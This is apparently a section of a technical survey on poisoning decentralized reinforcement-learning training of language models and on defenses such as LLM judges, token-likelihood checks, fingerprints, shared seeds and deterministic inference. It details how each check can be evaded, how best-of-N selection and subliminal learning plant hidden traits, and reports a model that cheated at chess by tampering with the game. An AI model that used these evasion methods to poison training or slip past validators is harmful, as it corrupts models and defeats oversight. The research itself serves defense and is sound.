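The text attack failed at very low attacker shares, while false arithmetic hardly weakened. Control over whole groups can't fully explain the difference. A vertical attacker with a 5% share can produce the maximum push of 0.5, but only in 5% of the groups, so its average push over the batch is 0.025. A horizontal attacker with the same share, whose answers are all correct, produces an average push of 0.048 if honest workers are right half the time.

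The two tests also used different attacks. Every honest answer has an opening, so each correct one reinforces an opening without the phrase. Few honest answers need 2 + 2, so fewer of them counteract the false sum. Testing the same attack in both kinds of network at low shares would show how much the network itself contributes.

Withholding the correct answers from the workers didn't help, because the attacker can generate several solutions to each problem, take the most common result as the probable answer and build its poisoned rollout around that. In tests of the text and long-answer attacks, this worked about as well as knowing the answers. These guesses should also get more accurate as training improves the model.

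The honest models' rewards fell considerably under the code attack and slightly under the text attack, so a trainer might have noticed the code attack. To test the effect of false arithmetic, Blagoev and colleagues gave the models separate questions that naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2, and accuracy dropped sharply. Such a failure can be hard to see in the average reward if few questions need that calculation.

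None of these attacks was designed to get past a defense, and the poisoned rollouts did not match honest ones in reward, length and likelihood at once. The modified solutions were correct from the first round, while the honest models at first wrote mostly gibberish. If the rewards had matched, the poisoned rollouts would have had almost no effect on training at that stage. The experiments show that models readily learn whatever accompanies a correct answer, but the 40 rounds this took are a poor guide to how fast a disguised attack would work.

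### Filtering by reward, and the KL penalty

A filter like Krum would discard rollouts with unusual rewards. Blagoev and colleagues argue that this wrongly treats variety as an attack. Early in training, a model depends on a few lucky, high-reward answers to learn. If only one answer in a group is correct and the filter removes it, the model learns nothing from the group.

Their objection is convincing for individual rollouts but less so for a worker's record over many rounds. If all workers use the same model on randomly assigned prompts and one of them is right every time while the others are right 10% of the time, luck is an unlikely explanation. Checking each worker's average reward would at least force the attacker to match the honest workers' rewards and accept less influence on the model. When participants train different models, as in the Gensyn system, a high average may just mean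 a worker has a better model.

Another possible safeguard is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. The original GRPO included it with a weight of 0.04. Many later systems leave it out. Liu and colleagues note that this saves memory and computation, and that the penalty matters less when a fixed rule computes the rewards. *DAPO* drops it because a reasoning model has to change a lot during training.

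Blagoev and colleagues repeated the text attack with KL penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection and slowed useful learning when there was no attack. A rough estimate shows why it protected so little. If the reference model would write the phrase once in a billion answers, always writing it adds about 21 (the natural logarithm of a billion) to the KL divergence of a whole answer. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens, so in a 200-token answer this comes to about 0.1. A weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.01, while the advantages that reinforce the phrase are often around 1. A weight large enough to stop the phrase would also stop the model from learning much else, because the penalty applies to useful changes too.

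### A second model as judge

A more selective defense is to have another language model read each rollout. Blagoev and colleagues gave the problem and the answer to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. It wrote a short criticism, then accepted or rejected the answer. Rejection set the reward to zero.

When a poisoned rollout gets zero reward in a group where other answers earn 1, it has a negative advantage, so training makes its contents less likely rather than just ignoring them. With this defense, the text and code attacks failed completely. The false-arithmetic attack succeeded for about 50 rounds, after which the honest models unlearned it. The judge didn't stop the long-answer attack. The code result deserves some caution, because Blagoev and colleagues write in a blog post about the work that they had not managed to use the judge successfully on code.

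They also measured how often different judges accepted 100 poisoned answers of each kind, with four attempts per answer, and how often those judges accepted good honest answers.

| Judge | Accepts false arithmetic | Accepts inserted text | Accepts good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, decides directly | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
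| 7 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most inserted text also rejected about a quarter of the good answers. These answers came from the dataset's own solutions, after the team removed a few that contained real mistakes, so the rate could differ for correct answers written by a model. Rejecting correct answers makes the model worse. If eight of 12 answers are correct and the judge rejects two of those, the two get an advantage of −1 instead of +0.71. The model then learns to avoid whatever they contain, so the judge's biases affect its training.

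A larger judge wasn't reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter judge was excellent on arithmetic and accepted nearly all the good answers, but its criticisms often omitted the inserted phrase. The sampling settings also mattered. Always choosing the judge's most probable next token worked very poorly, and sampling from too wide a range of tokens let too many attacks through by chance.

The push on the trait is proportional to the average reward of the poisoned rollouts minus that of the whole group, so how low the acceptance rate must be to prevent reinforcement depends on the rest of the group. If the judge accepts 37% of otherwise correct poisoned answers, training still reinforces them as long as the group's average reward is below 37%, which may well be the case early in training.

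A vertical attacker is harder to stop because its groups contain no honest answers to raise the average reward. Suppose it fills a group with six poisoned answers and six worthless ones, and the judge accepts one poisoned answer. That answer has an advantage of 3.32 and the other five poisoned answers have −0.30 each, so the trait still gains 1.8. If the judge accepts 1.54% of poisoned answers, about 9% of groups will have at least one accepted. In the other 91%, every reward is zero, so those groups provide no training signal against the trait. The judge still cuts the attacker's average push by about 97%, but the remaining push always favors the trait. This may help explain why false arithmetic, the vertical attack, held out longest of the three.

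Using the model being trained as its own judge would remove the need for a second model, but it didn't work. At first the model rarely produced a clear decision, and later it accepted everything. Training rewarded it only for its answers to the problems, not for judging correctly.

Blagoev and colleagues told their math judge to look for false calculations and irrelevant content, which is what their attacks contained. An attacker who knows about the judge could add text meant to persuade it, which Blagoev and colleagues leave to future work. The attacker could also choose a trait that isn't a mistake, such as the hidden preferences that got past a judge in experiments by Draganov and colleagues.

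## Rollouts that match the policy's likelihoods

When all workers share one policy, the trainer can check each rollout against its own copy. Such checks address three different questions:

- Did the right model process these tokens?
- Are the tokens plausible under that model?
- Did the worker sample the tokens from that model?

An honest rollout passes on all three counts, but a dishonest one may pass on some of them. For example, a worker could write a text by hand and then run the policy over it. The right model would have processed the tokens without generating them, and the tokens would be plausible if the text were ordinary enough.

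### The 50 likeliest tokens

Blagoev and colleagues tested a plausibility check against the attacks described in the previous section. Their honest workers sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens at each position, so each honest worker ran every incoming rollout through its own copy of the model, in a single pass, and accepted it only if every token was among the 50 most probable at its position.

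The check stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious code library, but not the false arithmetic. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that the model itself would sometimes write a 5 after "2 + 2 =", which puts the wrong digit among the 50 most likely tokens. This is plausible because the next token is probably a number and there are only ten digits. The check also didn't stop the needlessly long answers, because the attackers had picked those from the model's own output.

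The check limits a token's rank, not its probability. When the model gives 99.9% to one token, the other 49 in the top 50 share at most 0.1%, so a token with a probability of 0.002% can still pass. When the model is very uncertain, the 51st token can have a probability of almost 2%, and the check rejects it. The check is therefore loosest where the model is most certain, for instance when an attacker replaces a simple fact the model has learned with a falsehood.

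The check also weakens if an attack makes progress. Every rollout with "2 + 2 = 5" that passes the check makes the 5 more probable, and the next check uses the updated policy. If the honest models had learned the inserted phrase before anyone switched the check on, its tokens would have ranked high and passed.

### What a fingerprint proves

To generate each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and derives the token probabilities from it. A worker can send a compressed version of the hidden states as a fingerprint. A validator then recomputes the hidden states from the submitted text and compares them with the fingerprint.

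In the grail-v0 network, the fingerprint for each token is four bytes. The worker takes the 32 largest numbers in the hidden state, rounds them coarsely, multiplies them by random coefficients and adds up the results. The validator checks 16 positions per rollout and allows a small deviation, because different processors and software give slightly different hidden states. Templar Research puts the chance of guessing an acceptable value at 0.16% per position, assuming all values are equally likely. But sums of 32 random terms cluster around zero, so guessing zero would succeed more than 1% of the time at the widest tolerance, though guessing all 16 values would still be practically impossible.

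INTELLECT-2 used a similar method called TOPLOC, which records the final hidden states every 32 tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues report that this slowed generation by about 1%, and that validators can check rollouts up to 100 times faster than workers generate them.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text but not where the text came from, because anyone who has the model can run it over any text and send genuine fingerprints. *DiFR* calls such a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than proof that the model generated the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, make the same point about workers who hide secret data in a model's answers.

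Fingerprints work better against workers trying to save money than against poisoners. A worker who runs a smaller model to cut costs gains little if it must also run the full model on the finished text. A poisoner isn't trying to save money, so the extra run doesn't deter it. That run also costs less than honest work, since processing a finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating one.

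The grail-v0 validators also calculate each token's log-probability and compare it with the value the worker reports. A worker can pass this check too by running the right model over a fabricated text and reporting the correct values.

### Token probabilities in live networks

Templar Research reports that workers exploited this gap during grail-v0's early deployment. Some let a smaller model write the text and used the right model only for the fingerprints. Others made small changes to the text, which led to much shorter answers with less reasoning. The fingerprints passed in both cases. The network pays by the number of accepted rollouts, so these workers probably wanted to save effort rather than poison the model, but they still put text into the training data that the policy had not sampled.

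Templar Research responded with a check on how the token probabilities are distributed. The validator computes the probability of every token in the rollout under the right model, then checks the 10th percentile and, in harder cases, the median. A text by a smaller model contains more tokens to which the right model assigns a low probability, which lowers the 10th percentile. The validator computes these statistics for the whole rollout and again for just the beginning, because a small change there would barely affect statistics computed over thousands of ordinary tokens. Other statistics, such as skewness, proved too noisy.

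The network treats a low percentile as soft evidence. Honest rollouts occasionally fail this check too, because some prompts lead to less predictable text and sampling is random. A worker is banned immediately for about two hours if its fingerprint is wrong, but unusual probabilities lead to a ban only if a significant fraction of its inspected rollouts fail. This protects honest workers, but a worker who manipulates only a few rollouts can stay below the threshold. Templar Research gives no error rates for the check and says its long-term robustness is an open question.

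INTELLECT-2 had two related checks. The first required any rollout that ended before the maximum length to end on a token with a probability above 0.1, so that workers couldn't save computation by stopping early. This also rejects some honest rollouts, since when the end token has a probability of 0.05, an honest worker will still draw it one time in 20. For the second check, validators looked at the distribution of token probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues expect honest sampling to produce a single peak near 1, and text from a smaller model to have a second peak near 0.

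Templar Research instead says that large models often produce two peaks themselves, one of them near zero, and that smaller models produce a single peak near zero. The measurements in *DiFR* fit the account by Jaghouar and colleagues better. Only 10% of the tokens sampled by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a probability below 0.38, and only 1% had a probability below 0.06. However, these workers left out the least probable tokens when sampling, and other sampling settings could produce more low-probability tokens. A trainer should therefore measure the token probabilities in honest rollouts under its own settings before choosing a threshold.

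### What one unlikely token does to each statistic

Changing a single token can make a statement false. Suppose a rollout has 300 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.3. Replacing an average token with one that has a probability of 0.001, or a log-probability of −6.9, lowers the mean by 6.6/300, or 0.022.

Honest rollouts vary by more than that. In the *DiFR* tests of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the log-probabilities of individual tokens had a standard deviation of 0.59. If tokens were independent, the mean log-probability of 300 tokens would have a standard error of 0.034. The topic adds variation, because some texts are more predictable than others.

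The 10th percentile responds even less to a single improbable token. In a rollout of 300 tokens, it is roughly the 30th-lowest probability. One more improbable token replaces it with what used to be the 29th-lowest, which is usually almost the same. The median is even less sensitive. Percentiles are useful when a different model has written a large part of the text, as in some of the manipulated grail-v0 rollouts.

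Checking each token can detect a single change, but an honest rollout then has 300 chances to fail. In the same tests, about one honest token in 1,000 had a probability below 2%. A trainer who rejected every rollout with such a token would lose about a quarter of the honest ones. With a limit of 6%, the trainer would lose about 95% of them.

The trainer can avoid most of these false alarms by applying the workers' sampling limits, as Blagoev and colleagues did. Some still occur when the hardware differs, because a token just inside the limit on one machine can be just outside it on another. Workers in the *DiFR* tests sampled from the 50 most likely tokens and also excluded the least likely ones, which together made up about 5% of the probability. The next table compares three statistics for the 30-billion-parameter model. The trainer ran its calculation on an H200 processor.

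| Statistic | Honest, H200 | Honest, A100 | H200, wrong seed | H200, weights compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 10th percentile of token probability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Tokens outside the sampling limits | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.01% | 1.14% |

Compressing the weights changes all three statistics, and the share of tokens outside the limits changes most. But if 0.11% of an honest worker's tokens fall outside the limits, a trainer that rejects a rollout for a single such token would reject about 28% of that worker's 300-token rollouts. Using the wrong seed changes none of the statistics, because the worker still samples from the right distribution.

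Averaging over more rollouts makes small shifts easier to detect. If a worker sends 96 rollouts of 300 tokens, the standard error of its mean log-probability is about 0.0035. Including one token with a probability of 0.001 in every rollout would shift that mean by about six standard errors. But an attacker can keep the mean at its normal value. In one *DiFR* test, a provider that used compressed weights brought the mean back to normal by lowering its sampling temperature, which makes a model choose probable tokens more often. Detectors based on the mean then did little better than guessing.

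### Checking the draw itself

A shared seed lets the trainer test whether the worker drew the submitted tokens from the model. Many inference programs choose a token by taking the model's score for each candidate, adding random noise and picking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the trainer can add the same noise to its own scores and see which token the worker should have submitted.

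Suppose the model's score for "4" after "2 + 2 =" is 6 points higher than its score for "5". At the usual temperature of 1, this gives the 5 a probability of about 0.25%, so it would easily be among the 50 most likely tokens. If the seed produces noise of 0.3 for the 4 and 1.1 for the 5, the 4 still scores 5.2 points higher, and a worker who submits a 5 has a discrepancy of 5.2. The 5 would score higher for only 0.25% of seeds, so with exact arithmetic the check would reject the wrong digit for the other 99.75%.

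The trainer or the network has to assign the seeds. If workers chose their own, they could try many and submit the result they liked best.

In practice, the worker's scores differ slightly from the trainer's because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1000 for 1000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from left to right, but 1010 if it adds the two fours first. Processors split long sums in different ways, so their rounding errors differ. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in the scores can change which one is chosen.

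*DiFR* measured how often the worker's token matched the one that the trainer's calculation predicted. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a larger Qwen3 model.

| Worker's setup, checked on an H200 | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, same software | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| A100, same software | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| H200, different software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| H200, weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
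| H200, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the noise rarely changes which one is chosen. A few hundred tokens are still enough for a trainer to detect a worker that ignores the seed altogether. But the trainer can't require a perfect match, because honest workers also produce mismatches. If they match on 99% of tokens, a 300-token rollout has three mismatches on average, and only about 5% of honest rollouts have none.

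The trainer therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and can use the size of the discrepancy to decide which. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a discrepancy of 5.2 would be strong evidence of manipulation, because fewer than one in 100,000 honest tokens within the sampling limits had a discrepancy that large on any of the setups. For the larger model on an A100, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 did, so about 3% to 26% of honest 300-token rollouts would contain at least one. The same wrong digit could therefore be much weaker evidence of manipulation in a network running the larger model on A100s.

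*DiFR* simulated a software fault that is closer to a subtle attack. At 1% of positions, the program chose at random between the model's two most likely tokens. For the larger Qwen3 model, the average discrepancy didn't reveal the fault, but a score that counted only the very largest discrepancies detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens, or about 33 rollouts of 300 tokens. This is enough to catch a worker that regularly sends altered rollouts, but not to identify a single altered rollout. The faults were also random, whereas an attacker would choose its changes to stay within the tolerance.

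We can measure a worker's remaining freedom by how much hidden information it can put into its choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues reduced this to less than 0.5% for the larger Qwen3 model, slowing data theft by a factor of more than 200. This suggests that a seed leaves a worker little room, but that may still be enough for poisoning. A thief has to alter enough tokens to transmit a large file, while a poisoner may need to alter only a few, if they always push the model in the same direction.

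### Reducing the numerical noise

More precise arithmetic reduces the tolerance a trainer needs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four benchmarks, using A100, L40S and H100 processors. The models always took the most probable token, so only rounding could make their answers differ. The researchers counted a problem as different if the answers from any two types of processor differed in at least one token.

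| Arithmetic | Problems with different answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit | 31–100% |
| 32-bit | 0–0.51% |
| 32-bit, with a fixed order of addition in the model's main matrix calculations | 0–0.08% |

These percentages look much worse than the match rates in *DiFR* because the machines generated their answers separately. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer usually changes too. A trainer that checks a rollout feeds in the worker's own tokens, so each mismatch counts only once.

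More precision makes mismatches rarer, but only identical arithmetic eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues found that the two best tokens were within 0.1 points of each other at about 1% of positions, and within 0.001 points at about one position in 10,000. The number of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the noise, so reducing the noise tenfold prevents about 90% of the mismatches. With a fixed order of addition, one problem in the whole experiment still came out differently, because the attention calculation still used a different order on the H100.

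Differences in setup can look like numerical noise. One model's prompt template automatically included the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran their tests over two days, the change in date alone altered up to 37.6% of the answers. A trainer therefore has to fix the exact prompt text before it can judge whether a worker's tokens match.

### Identical results, bit for bit

Complete agreement is possible under controlled conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained identical results from standard software on NVIDIA processors when five conditions were the same:

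- the type of processor
- the exact model weights
- the software versions
- the way the worker divided the model between processors
- the number of texts it processed together at each step

The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU. The program exactly reproduced every intermediate value in the parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Cankaya tested in detail. A validator therefore doesn't necessarily need the same hardware as the worker, though imitating that hardware is slow.

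Exact results make random spot checks much more powerful, because any mismatch shows that the worker broke the rules. If a worker falsifies a fraction p of its rollouts and the validator checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 1% falsified rollouts and 300 checks, this is 95%. A statistical check needs additional evidence, because honest rollouts also contain mismatches.

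These conditions are hard to meet in an open network. Grail-v0 encourages workers to use any hardware and to write their own faster software. For exact checks, workers would have to use approved software or disclose their own. They would also have to record how many texts they processed together at every step, which changes constantly on a busy machine. The validator would need the same version of the policy, which may already be several steps old.

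Other researchers make the arithmetic reproducible so that workers have less to record. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that gives the same result however many texts a processor handles at once. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, and the company later helped extend the method to reproducible reinforcement learning. According to Cankaya, such software reduces throughput by about 20%. *BlockLock* (2026) also guarantees identical results whatever other texts a machine is processing, but only within one deployment. Each type of processor counts as a separate deployment, so the guarantee doesn't cover a worker with an A100 and a validator with an H100.

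Cryptographic proofs would let a validator confirm the calculation without repeating it. In *Sable* (2026), the validator recomputes the seed and the random values used for sampling, then checks a proof that the model's calculation with those values gives the submitted tokens. A proof made with different weights fails before any computationally intensive work begins. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce such proofs. *DiFR* cites an earlier system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

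### Workers with different models

All of these checks except cryptographic proofs need a copy of the model that was supposed to produce the rollout. In a network like Gensyn's, where each participant trains its own model, a validator would have to keep an up-to-date copy of every participant's model. Blagoev and colleagues consider this infeasible.

A participant could instead test incoming rollouts against its own model, but this would reject many honest ones. When tested against a larger model, a smaller model's text looks suspicious even if its owner is honest, and INTELLECT-2 used this pattern to detect cheating. The more sensitive tests would be even less suitable. With a shared seed, *DiFR* can distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself within 300 tokens, so it would certainly flag a rollout from an unrelated model. Loosening the limits until honest rollouts passed would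 also let more poisoned ones through.

Even if validators could reproduce every calculation exactly, or received a cryptographic proof of each one, they would confirm only that a rollout came from its owner's model. An attacker could train its own model to write the false arithmetic or the inserted phrase, then sample from it honestly with the assigned seed, and every token would match. An attacker can't do this in a network with one shared policy, because the trainer decides which model the workers must use.

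## Genuine samples that still carry a bias

A worker can bias training without writing or altering any tokens. It samples several answers to a prompt from the right policy, with the right settings, and submits the one it prefers. Every token came from the model, so the fingerprints match and the token probabilities look normal. A check against a sampling seed also passes if the worker was free to pick the seed. The only dishonest step is the selection, and the submitted text contains no trace of the discarded answers.

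### How far choosing can shift the answers

Suppose a worker draws N answers and submits the one it most wants the model to learn. Let u be an answer's place in the policy's whole range of answers, from 0 for the least wanted to 1 for the most wanted. Honest samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N tends to lie near 1, with a density of N · uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of this density over the submitted answers:

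log N + (N − 1) · mean(log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. With natural logarithms, this comes to 1.20 for eight samples and 3.39 for 80.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is nearly exact if the policy hardly ever produces the same answer twice in N tries, but it can be far too high otherwise. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula increases without limit as N grows.

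A worker that selects for a single trait also stays below the bound. If 10% of the policy's answers have the trait, the chance that at least one of eight samples has it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The trait then appears in 57% of the answers the worker submits, and the divergence is 0.67.

| Samples per submitted answer | Upper bound on the divergence | Trait in 10% of honest answers | Trait in 1% | Trait in 0.1% |
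|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 3.39 | nearly 100% | 55% | 8% |

Selecting one of N samples can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of other divergences. The limiting case of that family gives a bound of log N, which is the same N-fold limit on a logarithmic scale. So a worker limited to genuine samples can only strengthen something the model already does now and then, and can't teach it a phrase it would write once in a billion answers.

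If this worker supplies 20% of the rollouts and picks each from eight samples, the trait's frequency in the whole pool rises from 10% to about 19%. A model that copied the pool would then show the trait in 19% of its answers, which gives the worker more answers with the trait to choose from. Two more rounds would raise the frequency to 32% and then 45%. The bound is measured from the current policy in each round, so it doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over many rounds.

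GRPO reinforces a trait only if it goes together with a high reward, rather than copying the whole pool, so the worker has to select for both trait and reward. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the trait is equally common in correct and wrong ones. To keep its rewards normal, the worker submits as many wrong answers as correct ones, but it picks correct answers with the trait and wrong answers without it. If it draws eight samples for each answer it submits, it finds a correct answer with the trait 34% of the time. This gives about a third of the push available to a worker that can write the trait into every correct answer, by the formula in the section on rewards. With 80 samples, it gets 98% of that push.

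A trainer who knows which trait to count can easily detect strong selection. If selection raises the trait's rate from 10% to 57%, ten rollouts typically give odds of about 800 to 1 that the worker is selecting. Weak selection is harder to detect and requires little extra sampling. A worker can raise the rate from 10% to 16% by drawing a second sample for two thirds of its rollouts, and chance could still explain that increase in a batch of 96 rollouts.

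Stronger selection requires the attacker to generate more answers. An attacker that supplies a fifth of the pool and picks each rollout from eight samples has to generate twice as many answers as all the honest workers together. It can use its samples more efficiently when it has to submit several answers to the same prompt. If it has to submit three, it can generate 24 and submit the best three. The trait then appears in 69% of its answers, compared with 57% when it picks the best from each group of eight.

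### Choosing the longest correct answer

Blagoev and colleagues used selection for their long-answer attack, which was meant to make the finished model expensive to run. The attacker sampled 80 answers to each question from the model in training and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. When the attacker supplied a quarter of the rollouts, the honest models' answers grew to more than twice their usual length.

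The attack worked even better when the workers shared every prompt. It also worked better on models with 3 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models can produce longer chains of reasoning. Neither the likelihood check nor the judge stopped it, because the answers were typical of the model and correct.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tokens for each task. Their experiments already had a limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and the answers doubled in length within it. A tighter limit would cap the damage, but it would also cut off honest solutions to hard problems. Raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 tokens didn't make the answers much longer, so the original limit probably wasn't restricting the attack.

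The attack was not disguised. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of 80 samples can beat a fresh sample up to 80 times out of 81, so a trainer who compared the lengths of workers' answers on similar prompts would soon notice the attack. Some networks also discourage long answers. Templar Research's grail-v0, for example, ranks groups of rollouts partly by reward per token. The experiment therefore shows that models learn from selected samples, but not that selection on length would go unnoticed.

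### Taking the choice away

A network can remove a worker's choice of which samples to submit by assigning the prompt, policy version, sampling seed and number of answers in advance, and accepting nothing else. With the seed fixed, there is essentially one correct answer to submit. Rounding errors can still change a token, but *DiFR* found that there are typically only two or three candidates when this happens.

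Fixing which prompts a worker receives doesn't by itself stop the worker from choosing which answers to submit. In INTELLECT-2, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe it, the formula for assigning problems multiplies the worker's address by the training step and adds the number of rollouts the worker has already submitted for that step. Because only submissions raise that number, a worker can discard an unwanted answer and sample again on the same problem. The system's checks on the sampled tokens use probabilities and don't tie the tokens to a seed.

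The number of answers matters as much as the seed, because a worker that can skip seeds can still choose which answers to submit. But a network has to tolerate some missing answers, since honest machines crash and lose their connections. If it tolerates 10%, a worker can drop only answers without the trait and raise the trait's frequency from 10% to 11.1%. The trainer could prevent this by giving the missing seeds to another worker, who should get the same answers.

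The main drawback is that everyone has to calculate in the same way. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference system built for this purpose. In 10,000 runs on a set of 1,000 prompts, two separate machines with H100 processors gave bit-identical results. The model's scores differed by about one ten-millionth between an A100 and an H100, so the system needs separate validators for each type of processor.

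In *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, EigenCloud reports that its own system runs matrix calculations at 95–98% of the standard library's speed. The company also mentions disabling other optimizations, so the total slowdown may be larger. For an open network, restricting the hardware is probably a bigger drawback than the slowdown. The network would have to turn away volunteers with unusual processors or maintain a pool of validators for each type of processor. Allowing small mismatches instead would give workers back a little of their freedom to choose.

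### Traits that don't appear in the text

So far the attacker has selected for something a trainer could in principle count, such as length or a habit of phrasing. But a model can also learn a trait, such as the hidden preferences in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this phenomenon in *Subliminal Learning*.

The researchers first give a model a trait, by prompting or fine-tuning it, and call the result the teacher. The teacher then produces material unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, code or reasoning about math problems. After filtering out anything that refers to the trait, they train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains.

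In the best-known test, the teacher model had a preference for owls and generated only numbers. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favorite. Harmful tendencies also passed through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a student picked up such tendencies from reasoning that had passed a filter for correct answers and acceptable content.

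Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden signal by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify them. Neither method reliably revealed the trait.

The effect usually requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other and probably share a starting point.

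Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains this condition. The idea is easiest to see for a squared error. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to its parameters. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original model and takes one small step to imitate the teacher moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is

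Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The inputs affect the size of the movement toward the teacher but never its sign. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

The shared starting point is not always necessary. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring a liking for Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between different model families through ordinary-looking text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that such transfer is possible when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. A preference can influence word choice in more ways in broad text than in a list of numbers, so this may partly be a different effect.

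A network in which everyone trains one policy meets the condition exactly. An attacker could prompt its copy of the policy to have a hidden preference and submit the output, but these rollouts would not be genuine samples, because an honest worker would have used the policy without the extra prompt. Hu and colleagues report that a Qwen model's average loss on such number lists, apparently per token, is 0.516 with its default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's. For someone who knows the teacher's prompt, twelve tokens therefore contain about as much evidence of tampering as a whole answer chosen from eight samples. An assigned seed would also expose such a worker quickly.

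More complex traits can also pass to a student this way, though often only with information that rollouts don't include. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with a man's name. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

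In both of these tests the student learned from the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position, which contain far more information than the single token the teacher chose. In a third test, the teacher had learned to imitate a small random network. The student picked up part of this skill from the probabilities, but only the answer format from the text. Text was still enough to improve a weak skill. Students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and to 59.8% in a modified setup. A rollout worker that sends only text has less influence than a teacher that shares its probabilities.

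### Ordinary examples that add up

An attacker limited to genuine samples can't use a separate teacher, but it may be able to produce a hidden effect just by choosing among them. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which changes a model's behavior by selecting from existing data.

They start with a preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They then describe the behavior they want in a system prompt s, such as an instruction to love owls, and ask how much s strengthens a model's own preference for r⁺:

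score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

The student trains only on the highest-scoring pairs and never sees the system prompt. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that the experimenters removed examples directly related to the behavior, so the remaining pairs looked like normal training data for a helpful assistant.

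Nevertheless, some students showed a preference for a particular animal, some took on the persona of an evil ruler, and some answered in a language that didn't occur in the data. According to the *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* abstract, the same selected pairs also worked on models with other architectures. The method therefore depends less on a shared starting point than training on number lists does.

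Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for small coordinated gradient shifts. They observe that a model's log-probabilities behave approximately like inner products between two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer. On this view, a system prompt corresponds to a direction, and nearly every training example points very slightly along that direction or against it. These small contributions mostly cancel in a random collection, but in a selected one they all have the same sign and add up. A person or judge model checking the examples one at a time finds nothing, because no single example has a noticeable effect.

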